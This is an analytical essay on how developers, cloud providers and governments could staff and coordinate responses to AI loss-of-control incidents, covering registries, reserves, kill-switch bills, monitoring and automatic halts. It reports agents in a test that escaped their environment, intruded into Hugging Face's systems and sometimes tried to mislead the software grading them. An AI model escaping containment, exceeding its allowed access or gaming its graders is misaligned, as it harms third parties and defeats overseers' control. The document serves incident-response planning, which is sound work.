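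The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself to outside machines but can't improve itself any further. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps and overlaps. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, access to public computers or eligibility for government contracts. It might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

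For staffing, the most useful result might be a list of people who appear in more than one company's plan. Suppose four companies each expect 20 investigators from the same security firm, which has only 30. Each plan looks adequate on its own, but together they require 80 investigators. No company could find the shortfall from its own plan, but a reviewer with all four could. The same check would show whether two developers were relying on the same evaluators or the same cloud provider's night shift.

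Mengesha anticipates several objections to the registry. Companies may hide what they can do from rivals and foreign governments, so some filings would have to stay restricted. Companies might also file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out, and having a plan on file might make everyone overconfident. Another objection is that a registry without enforcement guarantees nothing. Mengesha replies that it is better to have an imperfect registry soon than to wait for a perfect one. It could start with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

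That modest version is easy to support, but the fuller one raises harder questions, especially about the bonds. A company that would lose money whenever it missed a trigger would have a reason to file vague triggers, or to set them so high that they would never go off. The paper acknowledges that companies may leave their plans vague, but it reports no trial of its proposed mechanism, so whether exchanging plans shortens a response is still a matter of judgment. Exercises would provide the first evidence. The exchange would be worth the trouble if participants who had read each other's plans reached the right person faster than those who hadn't.

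### What can cloud providers add?

Many AI developers and their customers run models on machines rented from a cloud provider. The provider already staffs its operations around the clock, so at any hour it can find out which account is using a machine, preserve the machine's records and suspend the account. But it usually can't tell what a model is doing. A runaway agent and a legitimate research job can both look to the provider like a customer using a lot of computing power.

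The cloud provider is most useful when an incident spreads beyond the developer's own systems. A tool like OpenAI's Control Room can only stop jobs that it manages. If an agent is running on machines in someone else's account, the developer may have no way to identify the owner or shut the machines down. In July, both companies' responders found the same outside storage account. The host of such an account could normally tell who opened it and when, and could freeze its contents before anyone deleted them.

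AWS has published procedures for some of this. Anyone can report abuse through a public form. AWS then notifies the customer and, under its guidance, may block the customer's resources or suspend the account if it gets no answer within 24 hours. That wait is reasonable for a neglected server that sends spam, but in July the agents that broke into Hugging Face took control of several groups of machines in about half that time. AWS's customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately if the account threatens the security of its services or of other people, but somebody at AWS first has to recognize that one report among many is urgent.

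Customers can reach AWS faster. Those who pay for higher levels of support can reach an engineer at any hour, and each account can list a security contact for AWS to alert. So a developer who wants its own jobs stopped should get an answer from AWS sooner than a victim reporting someone else's jobs. A small company under attack by an AI agent may not be a customer of the provider hosting the agent, and the public form may be its only way to report the attack.

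Suspending an account can also do harm. If a developer serves a hospital and runs a suspicious test from one account, suspension stops both. Shutting machines down may erase whatever they held in temporary memory, which investigators might have needed. The provider can't weigh these costs without the developer's help, and the developer can't always act without the provider's. They could agree on the division of labor in advance:

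- The developer keeps research and public services in separate accounts and gives the provider a list of which is which.
- The developer's incident commander decides what to stop, and the provider's duty engineer stops it.
- The provider copies disks and login records first, unless the commander decides that harm is spreading too fast.
- If nobody at the developer answers within an agreed time, the provider may cut the research account off from the internet but must leave the public services running.

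The provider also needs to verify who is calling. An attacker who impersonated the incident commander could shut down a rival's model or a hospital's assistant with one call. Calling back on a number the developer registered earlier would take a minute or two and prevent most such attacks, provided the number works when the developer's own systems are down.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computers to AI companies and also develop their own models. A developer may hesitate to tell its cloud provider that its newest model has escaped if the provider sells a competing one. The provider may hesitate to suspend a large customer, since doing so wrongly could lose it a contract and bring a lawsuit. A written agreement would help with both worries if it kept incident reports away from the provider's own model developers and protected the provider when it followed the agreed steps in good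 faith.

The developer could rehearse this by running another harmless job on a Sunday morning, telephoning the provider, and timing how long it takes to preserve the job's records and stop the job. The developer could then report a second harmless job through the public abuse form, as a stranger would, and see how much longer that takes.

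## How can governments mobilize AI experts?

A government can give itself the power to order a developer to accept a rival's help, or a cloud provider to suspend a customer, even if the company objects. To use that power well, it needs people who can work out within hours what a model is doing, and most of those people work for the companies it would be directing.

### Four places to find people

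Governments should be able to reach their own specialists fastest. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test advanced models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that the British institute had published research on more than 30 of these models by December 2025, so its staff might already know a model involved in an incident, or an earlier version of it. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, while CAISI has been much smaller. But staff who test models during office hours aren't on call at night or on weekends unless their jobs include it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that such institutes need formal crisis-response mandates, and funding to carry them out, in addition to their advisory work.

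Governments can also keep a reserve of people with other jobs, hire contractors, or direct a company's own employees. The entries below are rough judgments about how each group would perform in an AI incident.

| Source | Speed | Numbers | Security clearance | Pay | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Minutes if on call, otherwise the next working day | Dozens to the low hundreds | Complete before they start work | Government salaries, well below those at leading AI companies | They may hope to work for the company later |
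| Reserve | A day or more | Perhaps hundreds, few of whom know a given model | Must be arranged in advance and renewed | A daily rate, or their usual salary | They may work for the company or a rival, or own shares in one |
| Contractors | Hours with a retainer, weeks without | Depends on the firm's other clients | Some firms have cleared staff | High, and partly paid in advance | The firm may want the company as a client |
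| Company employees under official direction | Minutes | The few who know the model | Seldom needed for their employer's own records | The company pays | Their employer may lose money or face blame |

Clearance often takes months, so starting the process during an incident is too late. In the first hours, though, clearance may matter less than access to the company's logs, which are usually commercial secrets rather than state secrets. After the July incident, OpenAI declined a request for its logs from two members of Congress, The Next Web reported. Signing an access agreement before an incident could save more time than clearing more experts. Clearance is essential when the evidence comes from an intelligence agency, such as evidence about who is behind a wave of misuse.

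Conflicts of interest could also disqualify reservists at the last minute. American criminal law bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they have a waiver, and many AI specialists own shares in a developer. When officials recruit reservists, they should therefore record which companies each one can work on.

A company's employees know its AI systems best, but they also have the strongest conflict of interest. Governments can use their knowledge without relying on their judgment by letting them operate the systems while a government specialist checks the results.

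### What have existing reserves managed?

Through its Surge Capacity Force, FEMA borrows volunteers from other federal agencies. The homeland security secretary activates the force, and volunteers serve for up to 45 days with their supervisors' consent. FEMA first used it in 2012, when more than 1,000 employees of other homeland security agencies helped after Hurricane Sandy. In 2017, after three major hurricanes in quick succession, the Department of Homeland Security opened it to the rest of the federal government, and more than 2,000 people served.

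Many of those volunteers helped survivors register for aid after a few days of training. Their work resembles what abuse reviewers do in a misuse wave, so the force is good evidence that a government can find many people for such tasks. It is little help in estimating how quickly a government could find three people who can interpret a model's behavior.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve buys expertise from private firms. Under a law that took effect in February 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency signs contracts with trusted firms in advance, using a budget of about €36 million over three years. A member state that suffers a serious attack can then ask for responders, and should get a decision within 48 hours. Governments can use leftover prepaid hours for preparation, such as testing their systems. This seems a sensible way to pay for people who may never be called. Two days is a reasonable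 wait for help rebuilding systems, but far too long for help deciding whether to halt a model. The reserve is also too new to have much of a record.

Strict activation rules can leave a reserve unused, as happened in Michigan. The state founded its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013 and recruited about 100 volunteers with computer security skills. At first they could deploy only if the governor declared a state of emergency. For years no attack led to a declaration, so the volunteers trained but did not deploy. In 2017 a new law let the state's technology department send them when a town, school or other organization asked for help. It also required background checks and protected volunteers from most lawsuits. An AI reserve that only a president or prime minister could activate might also sit idle, including during the smaller incidents from which its members would learn the most.

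A reserve of specialists has to be much larger than the group a government expects to need. Suppose a government wants three specialists on a call within two hours on any night, and each member of the reserve has a one-in-four chance of being awake, free and without a conflict. It would get at least three 61% of the time with 12 members and 91% of the time with 20. These figures assume that members are unavailable for unrelated reasons. That assumption is weakest on public holidays, when many members may be away at once.

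### What can responders achieve once control is lost?

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses in preparedness for all three parts of a loss-of-control emergency: detection, escalation and containment. Governments and companies had no shared way of recognizing such an event and no clear threshold for when one should set off an emergency response. Containment might also fail if a system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

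The missing threshold matters most for staffing, because a duty officer can't justify waking 20 people if nobody has defined which incidents warrant it. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises. They also recommend that governments set up channels through which developers' employees can report concerns, and protect those who use them. They want companies, AI institutes and government departments to coordinate better. Their main recommendations do not include a reserve of responders or a number of staff.

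The report came out a year before the July incident, which supports some of its concerns. On June 27, no threshold required OpenAI's on-call staff to escalate. OpenAI has since written such thresholds, so the findings on that point are probably out of date for at least one company, though they may still hold for governments.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is more pessimistic about what a response can do. The paper covers only catastrophic cases, and separates those where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Responders can help only in the costly cases, so only those need a call-out plan. For the impossible cases, the only useful work is prevention years earlier, such as making sure that humans can physically shut down power supplies.

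Some costly incidents may move too fast for governments to call in experts. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, from cases where a system actively works against human control. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like those that stop stock trading when prices collapse. When a system works against human control, people should take increasingly severe steps, each approved by a higher level of authority.

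| Severity class | Examples of containment | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, or isolating systems up to a whole data center | Usually the developer |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centers or parts of a network | Governments, cloud providers and network operators |
| 2 | Shutting down power and other essential infrastructure | The highest political leaders |

The last column is partly inferred from the measures. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to involve just two or three data centers, because an incident that spreads beyond one site has probably spread widely. A government might therefore have to go almost directly from watching one company to coordinating dozens of organizations, so it has good reason to put its experts on notice while an incident is still in class 0.

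Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. Using them would require very strong evidence that the threat was real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that responders may be unable to get it quickly. Responders would also have to stay after containment, because lifting the restrictions before removing the threat would restart the emergency. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale when OpenAI resumed testing on July 7.

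The framework is an untested proposal, and it does not cover detection and verification, where most of July's delays occurred. Under its definitions, the response to the July incident was class 0 at most, because OpenAI could stop its own runs. Governments are likely to see many more incidents of that size than catastrophes. In these smaller incidents, the company would do the work while government experts mostly advised and checked it.

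### China's emergency system

China can manage AI incidents through the emergency system it already uses for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics, which assigns responsibilities in advance and lets officials mobilize resources quickly. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how AI was added to this system. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten incident types, four severity levels and steps for each of the four phases.

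The guidelines are not binding, and China's AI rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. The paper therefore proposes extending the system to catastrophic risks. Regulators would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safeguards. Developers and authorities would have a dedicated line for reporting incidents, and companies that rent out computers would watch for signs of an AI system copying itself. Companies and agencies would regularly run drills based on past incidents and near misses. The paper covers prevention in much more detail than who would respond to an incident, an emphasis it compares to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

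In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators moved quickly to restrict it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organizations to monitor it in real time and shut down anything abnormal. The state could act fast partly because it controlled many of the users. But telling an agency not to use a program takes few specialists, so the episode doesn't show whether China could find people at night to assess a model already causing harm.

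### Which governments have plans and exercises?

The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil, using public information up to August 31, 2026. About 40% of them (nine or ten countries) had what it calls relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents. To qualify, a country needed an emergency plan that covers AI and a record of at least one exercise or real response since 2024. It also needed evidence of coordination between agencies, of improvements after an incident, or of recovery.

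The countries were better at watching for trouble than at responding to it.

| Arrangement | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | 9 or 10 |
| Notifying other countries and exercising with them | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |

The assessment can miss secret plans, and it notes that finding no evidence of an arrangement doesn't mean that a country has none. Most of the writing group work at Chinese institutions, and China is one of the countries assessed, although a Cambridge researcher co-led the project. A more serious limitation for staffing is that none of the emergency criteria covers how many people are on call or how fast they arrive. A country could meet all the criteria with a good plan and one weekday exercise, even if nobody was on call at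 weekends.

Published American exercises concentrate on senior decision-makers. Participants in a RAND series act as the National Security Council's most senior committee and recommend a response to an AI crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants played government departments that received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. They had to respond in real time as signs of foreign interference emerged. This design is more useful for responders because the hard part of a real incident is deciding whether one is happening. However, participants already had the intelligence when the exercise began.

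In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran a multinational public health exercise, Polaris II, that tested how countries would mobilize staff and share information across borders. A government could add AI specialists to a similar exercise at little cost and record how many it could find.

### When does a government find out?

Officials can't call in experts until they know about an incident. The table compares the legal deadlines for notifying officials with the 334 minutes OpenAI took on July 19 to get from an alert to its first halt.

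| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Multiple of 334 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 4 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 9 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 13 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 22 |
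| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 65 |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Signing the EU code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. Developers of the most capable models must meet the underlying law's reporting duty whether or not they sign the code.

All of these deadlines are much too long for a government to take part in the first decision to halt a model. In July, OpenAI disclosed its role about a day after discovering it, sooner than most of the rules would have required. Four days after OpenAI began stopping the runs, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed.

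Reports can still help with later decisions. If OpenAI had reported the July 5 compromise of its internal service within five days, an official would have had an account of agents taking over a server during a hacking test by the evening of July 10, just before the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16, and someone who read both reports might have connected them about three days before OpenAI's next alert. But OpenAI may have had no duty to report a problem that involved its own systems and an unreleased model. A report also helps only if a specialist reads it before the weekend.

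In many cases the reporting clock might not start until somebody has confirmed harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's definitions also mostly require harm. But a developer may detect the theft and never learn what the thieves did with the model. The World Health Organization avoids this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to notify it of even a single case.

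*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a wider trigger. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a structured argument that it doesn't threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate containment where necessary. This would catch near misses, but as written it applies only to models that the public can use, and the public could not use the main model in July. Ortega notes that companies could write the same kind of argument for models they use internally. The proposal would also produce far more reports, so the agency would need enough staff to sort the alarming ones from the trivial.

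### When should other countries get a call?

Gomez and colleagues also propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Officials would first ask whether AI caused the incident and whether the incident falls outside the scheme, as military uses might. An AI system helping with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of model weights, or a developer losing control of a model would then trigger an immediate international alarm, even without confirmed harm. For other incidents, the remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the severity of the harm, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that others share. The outcome is a full international response, an alert to other countries, or no action.

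The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five would have led to a full response, two to an alert and three to neither. Counting related cases together made a large difference. For example, people used Grok to make about 6,700 sexualized images an hour at the peak, but no single image would have been severe enough to count. The one loss-of-control case would have led only to an alert, and the criteria excluded a case in which a company had failed to pass on a credible warning.

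The designers tested their own scheme on incidents whose outcomes they knew. The breach of Hugging Face would probably have met the criteria for an immediate alarm, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But on June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff would first have had to classify the agents' behavior as a loss of control. In a related post, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado stress that triggers work only if it is clear who has which information at each stage.

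Countries also need to know whom to notify when a trigger is met. Only seven of the 24 countries in the November assessment had stable arrangements for notifying each other. The World Internet Conference suggests naming specialist contacts in each country and setting deadlines for their replies. Chatham House adds that governments should draft agreements before a crisis so that they can adopt them quickly. The list of contacts is much easier to arrange than the agreements, and it would be useful even if countries never agreed on the criteria.

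### Should a government be able to order a halt?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give that power to the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The order could range from suspending some users to shutting down the model. The company's own staff would carry it out, save the model and its records, and tell users. CISA would then verify that they had done so.

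Supporters argue that a company may keep a dangerous model running because it bears the cost of a halt, while other people suffer most of the harm. The bill would also require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Lieu, one of its two sponsors, said in a statement to Roll Call that the government needs "clear authority and process" for stopping rogue models (*AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Without that clarity, officials might spend the first hours of an emergency asking lawyers what they could do. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, had already found open questions about authority in the administration's AI plan.

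Opponents worry that the power to order a shutdown could cause a disaster. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* takes this view in its title. A mistaken order could cut off a model that hospitals or power companies rely on, and an attacker might forge an order. A government could also threaten a shutdown to punish or pressure a company it disliked. The bill addresses some of these risks by requiring a proportionate response and by having CISA consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But a company that appealed would have to obey the order while it waited for the secretary's answer, which could take five days. If a halt cost $10 million a day, a mistaken order could cost $50 million before the secretary had to answer.

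The fines are also weaker than they look. A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day, but if the model earned more than that, paying would be cheaper than complying. The attorney general could still go to court to enforce the order.

The bill might not have covered the July incident. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test but had left the controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue either side. The bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind. They should settle the question now, because a duty officer can't settle it overnight during an incident.

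The European Commission can already order a model's withdrawal from the EU market. The Next Web reports that nobody outside knows whether it has used this power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about it. Withdrawal suits a harm that builds up over weeks, such as the misuse of a popular image tool. It would do less against an agent running on the developer's own machines in another country.

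### Is the power useful without people to judge?

An official who can order a halt but can't interpret the evidence has to trust the company, trust its accuser or guess. As an invented example, suppose that someone asks the government ten times a year to stop a model that a company wants to keep running, and that the danger is real in two of those cases. Each halt costs $20 million in disruption, and halting in a real case prevents a $100 million loss.

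| Approach | Halts | Cost of disruption | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always halt | 10 | $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| Halt when specialists advise it | 3 | $60 million | $200 million | $140 million |

The last row assumes that the specialists recognize both real cases and dismiss seven of the eight false ones. Filling two seats around the clock takes about ten people, who would cost perhaps $4 million a year at $400,000 each. Even if the specialists took so long that half of each loss had already happened, the government would still come out $36 million ahead. In this example, the power has value only because specialists advise on its use.

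That overstates the case a little, because the power to order a company to stop its model can matter even if nobody uses it. A company that expects an order may stop its model sooner. It might even welcome the order, which could protect it from customers who would otherwise sue over a broken contract. Some emergencies would also be obvious to anyone.

The bill defines a covered incident so broadly that CISA would need experts to tell minor faults from serious threats. An AI system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend can qualify, even if it harms nobody, and ordinary faults could meet that description. The bill would let CISA investigate and demand documents, but it does not provide for on-call specialists. It would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, so CISA might first learn of one from the news.

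A government that can't hire enough specialists could rely partly on a default rule that a company must pause a research run unless it can show within a set time that the run is safe. OpenAI does this for its own most severe alerts. Officials would then have to assess only the company's argument instead of investigating from scratch. Outside evaluators who already work inside some companies might confirm the facts, provided they had no part in the decision.

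The American government would also have to connect its AI experts with the officials who have authority to act. CISA, which would handle the order, is part of the Department of Homeland Security, while CAISI, which tests models, is part of the Department of Commerce. The bill connects them only through consultation between their cabinet secretaries. If both secretaries were asleep, advice from a specialist who knew the model might take hours to reach the person who could act on it. CISA's duty officer should be able to phone an on-call specialist at CAISI directly, and both secretaries should name deputies who can approve an order at night.

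## How much of the extra work can AI agents do?

A duty officer who can't reach enough specialists at night can hand some of the work to AI agents. The best-documented example comes from July 2026, when Hugging Face had to work out what OpenAI's agents had done inside its systems.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried leading commercial models, but their requests contained large amounts of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish responders from attackers and blocked the requests. Staff then switched to GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Their analysis agents rebuilt the timeline, listed traces of the intrusion, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours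 instead of the usual days.

That estimate is believable. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions and groups them into about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, one person would need about 294 hours to read them all. Even if five analysts split the clusters and spent one minute on each, they would need about 21 hours apiece.

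But it is the staff's own estimate, since no second team did the same work without AI. The quick reconstruction also left important questions open. On July 16, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data. Eleven days later it published its full account, which Fortune (2026) describes as a 23-page report that OpenAI contributed to.

Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, so that a provider's safeguards can't lock them out and neither the attacker's data nor stolen credentials leave the company. Four days after the disclosure, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's site, urged every corporate security team to do this. Hugging Face has a business interest in this advice because it hosts open models, but both reasons would apply to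 a company with no such interest.

Preparation also matters because a team under attack has no time to test a model. Beforehand, the team could run the model on logs from an old incident and compare its findings with what investigators eventually established. The team should also make sure that somebody on call at night knows how to start the model.

### Sorting alerts and building a timeline

Hugging Face also credits AI with discovering the attack. A language model helps sort its security alerts, and the system revealed the intrusion by connecting several of them. But this was probably about two days after the first data leaked, and sorting alerts saves little time if the result doesn't page anyone.

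TNW reports that an automated investigator at OpenAI examines suspicious activity and can page staff. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. If running those models cost $50 million a year, monitoring would add $10 million, as much as 25 analysts at $400,000 each. That many analysts could keep about five people on duty around the clock, but they couldn't read everything that hundreds of agents write.

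An agent that does the first sorting has the same weakness as a tier 1 analyst, because nobody else sees the alerts it closes. Suppose it closes 950 alerts a day and one of them is real. Rechecking 50 of them at random each day would give about a 5% chance of catching that day's mistake, so finding the first one would take 19 days on average. The team would learn faster by adding test alerts whose correct answers it already knows.

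Building a timeline suits AI better, because the work is long and people can check the result against the log. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed records of millions of past model runs. Reading one million of them at one minute each would take nearly ten people a year, so software must have done most of the reading.

Checking the agents' work can use up much of the time they save. If the analysis agents got 1% of Hugging Face's 6,280 clusters wrong, they would have made about 63 mistakes, and finding them all would mean reading every cluster. It makes more sense to check every cluster that involves a credential or a customer's data. If there were 300 of those, this would take five hours at a minute each. A random sample of the rest would then show roughly how often the agents were wrong, though it could easily miss a single serious mistake.

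Neither company's account compares analysts who had AI with analysts who didn't. A fair test would give two groups, one with AI and one without, the same logs from a closed incident and measure both what each group missed and how long it took. If analysts' times typically vary by about half the average, the test would need about 16 people per group to reliably detect a halving of the average time, and about 63 per group to detect a cut of one quarter. Few companies have 126 suitable analysts, so the test might work best as a joint exercise like the electricity industry's GridEx.

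### Drafting fixes and informing those affected

OpenAI used its own models to search for weaknesses in critical parts of its infrastructure after the incident, and it is developing tools to repeat such tests regularly. This is a good use of AI because an engineer can test whether a reported weakness is real. A proposed fix is harder to judge. An agent could attack it in many ways overnight, but even if every attack failed, the fix might still be incomplete, as PHP's October fix was.

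Such tests can also become incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises companies to test their controls with both people and AI. It recommends using AI only where actions outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. With that precaution, a test on July 6, the day before OpenAI resumed testing, might have shown the company that agents could still get out of the rebuilt service.

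In July, people still seem to have been the ones who informed those affected. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentions using AI to contact anyone. OpenAI had others to deal with besides Hugging Face, because its agents had also used an account on another company's storage service and an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform.

Agents could match stolen credentials to their owners and draft notices in several languages. A person should still check who gets each notice, because a company can't take back a message that reveals one customer's data to another. The three agencies also want companies to set up channels for reports from outsiders. AI might help more there, by picking out the one urgent report among hundreds of complaints about spam.

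### What could go wrong with an AI investigator?

Refusals happen partly because providers cannot easily tell responders from attackers. A provider could approve a company's responders in advance and relax its safeguards for them. It would have to check each applicant, since attackers would pose as responders, and that is hard to do at 3 a.m. An approved company should still test its access on logs from old attacks. Hugging Face does not treat its experience as an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it told the providers what had happened.

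Running a model locally prevents leaks only if the company also controls what the model can do. For example, an agent that is reading stolen credentials doesn't need to be able to use them, and it probably doesn't need internet access.

Responders may also lose the model they rely on. An investigating agent that depended on one of the frontier models OpenAI paused in July would have stopped too. An agent covered by OpenAI's Control Room could also stop if the Control Room failed, because the jobs it covers stop by default. The agents that investigate an incident should therefore run on separate machines with their own off switch.

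Governments could cause the same problem by ordering an AI shutdown. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organizations need a plan for one. A response team's plan could be as simple as one drill a year without AI, so that staff remember how to read a log themselves.

Using a closely related model to investigate another model is also risky. The two may have learned similar habits from similar training, so the investigating model might treat the other's behavior as normal. OpenAI found that agents in the July incident had sometimes tried to mislead the software grading their work, but it found little sign that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. That is a reason to have people read some of the evidence directly.

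A company can use another developer's model, but it may not know which one to avoid. When Hugging Face chose GLM 5.2, it didn't know which model the attacker was using, so it couldn't rule out GLM 5.2. Using two unrelated models would give some protection. If each independently missed 10% of the important events, together they would miss only 1%, compared with 10% if they had the same blind spots.

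### Should a model stop automatically?

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, but that people make the decision for now. A training job already stops automatically in one narrow case, when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

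The main argument for automatic shutdown is speed. On the weekend of July 11 and 12, the agents in Hugging Face's systems carried out about 245 logged actions an hour. At that pace, they would carry out about 120 more actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows responders to clear an alert, but only two or three in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs. The American government is also pressing for speed. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the agency issued new defensive guidance in December as AI-assisted attacks became more common.

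An automatic halt also works when the engineer is asleep, and nobody can delay it to meet a release date. A rule that stopped any run in which agents exchanged messages without permission would have stopped the test on June 27, whatever the on-call staff thought.

That example also shows the weakness of the argument, because somebody would have had to write the rule before June 27. Software can stop a run only for reasons that people have thought of, and the staff on duty may be the only ones who notice something new. The staff may start to assume that anything an automatic system leaves running is safe if it has been stopping runs reliably for months.

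The argument for having a human decide whether to halt a model is strongest for public models, where a halt can hurt people outside the company and someone should be accountable for it. Automating the decision also adds a risk, because an attacker could trigger a halt to shut down a competitor or an emergency service without breaking into its systems.

People can make part of the decision in advance. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers write a policy with a response for each defined scenario and build systems that enforce it automatically. For a research run, the policy could require an immediate halt for a few unmistakable events, such as a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment. For a public service, the system could automatically apply a limited restriction while a person decides whether to go further. OpenAI's planned automatic stop for unanswered pages is another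 compromise, since the system acts when the person paged does not respond.

### Is a mistaken restart worse than a mistaken halt?

A mistaken halt costs money for as long as it lasts. Suppose a paused research run costs $100,000 a day. If a person restarts it after half an hour, the mistake costs about $2,100. If halting early would prevent a $10 million loss in a real incident, it is worth doing when the chance that the incident is real is above about 0.02%. For a public service that loses $10 million a day when halted, the same half hour costs about $208,000, and the threshold rises to about 2%.

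Long halts, however, can hurt a company competitively. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some AI training for two weeks. The company later said that pausing its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Those pauses were deliberate, but a mistaken one of the same length would do as much harm.

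A mistaken restart can cost far more than a mistaken halt, because the harm continues until someone notices it again. Automatic halts therefore cost little only if people can restart runs quickly, but quick restarts are dangerous. The risk depends on the length of the review before the restart. In an invented example, automatic systems halt research runs 100 times a year, five of them for real problems, and each mistaken restart costs $10 million. A half-hour review misses one real problem in five, while a full day's review misses one in fifty.

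| Review before a restart | Cost of needless pauses | Expected loss from mistaken restarts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour for every run | $0.2 million | $10 million | $10.2 million |
| A full day for every run | $9.5 million | $1 million | $10.5 million |
| Half an hour for the 80 plainest false alarms, a full day for the other 20 | $1.7 million | $1 million | $2.7 million |

The third approach is by far the cheapest, but only if all five real problems are among the 20 that get a full day. If reviewers wrongly cleared one of them early each year, the total would rise to about $12.5 million, more than either of the other approaches. An agent could prepare the evidence for the short review, but anything it can't explain should go to people for the full-day review.

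OpenAI has become more cautious about restarts. After the July incident, it did not automatically let even lower-risk cybersecurity tests resume. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI concedes that making one as rigorous for AI will be hard.

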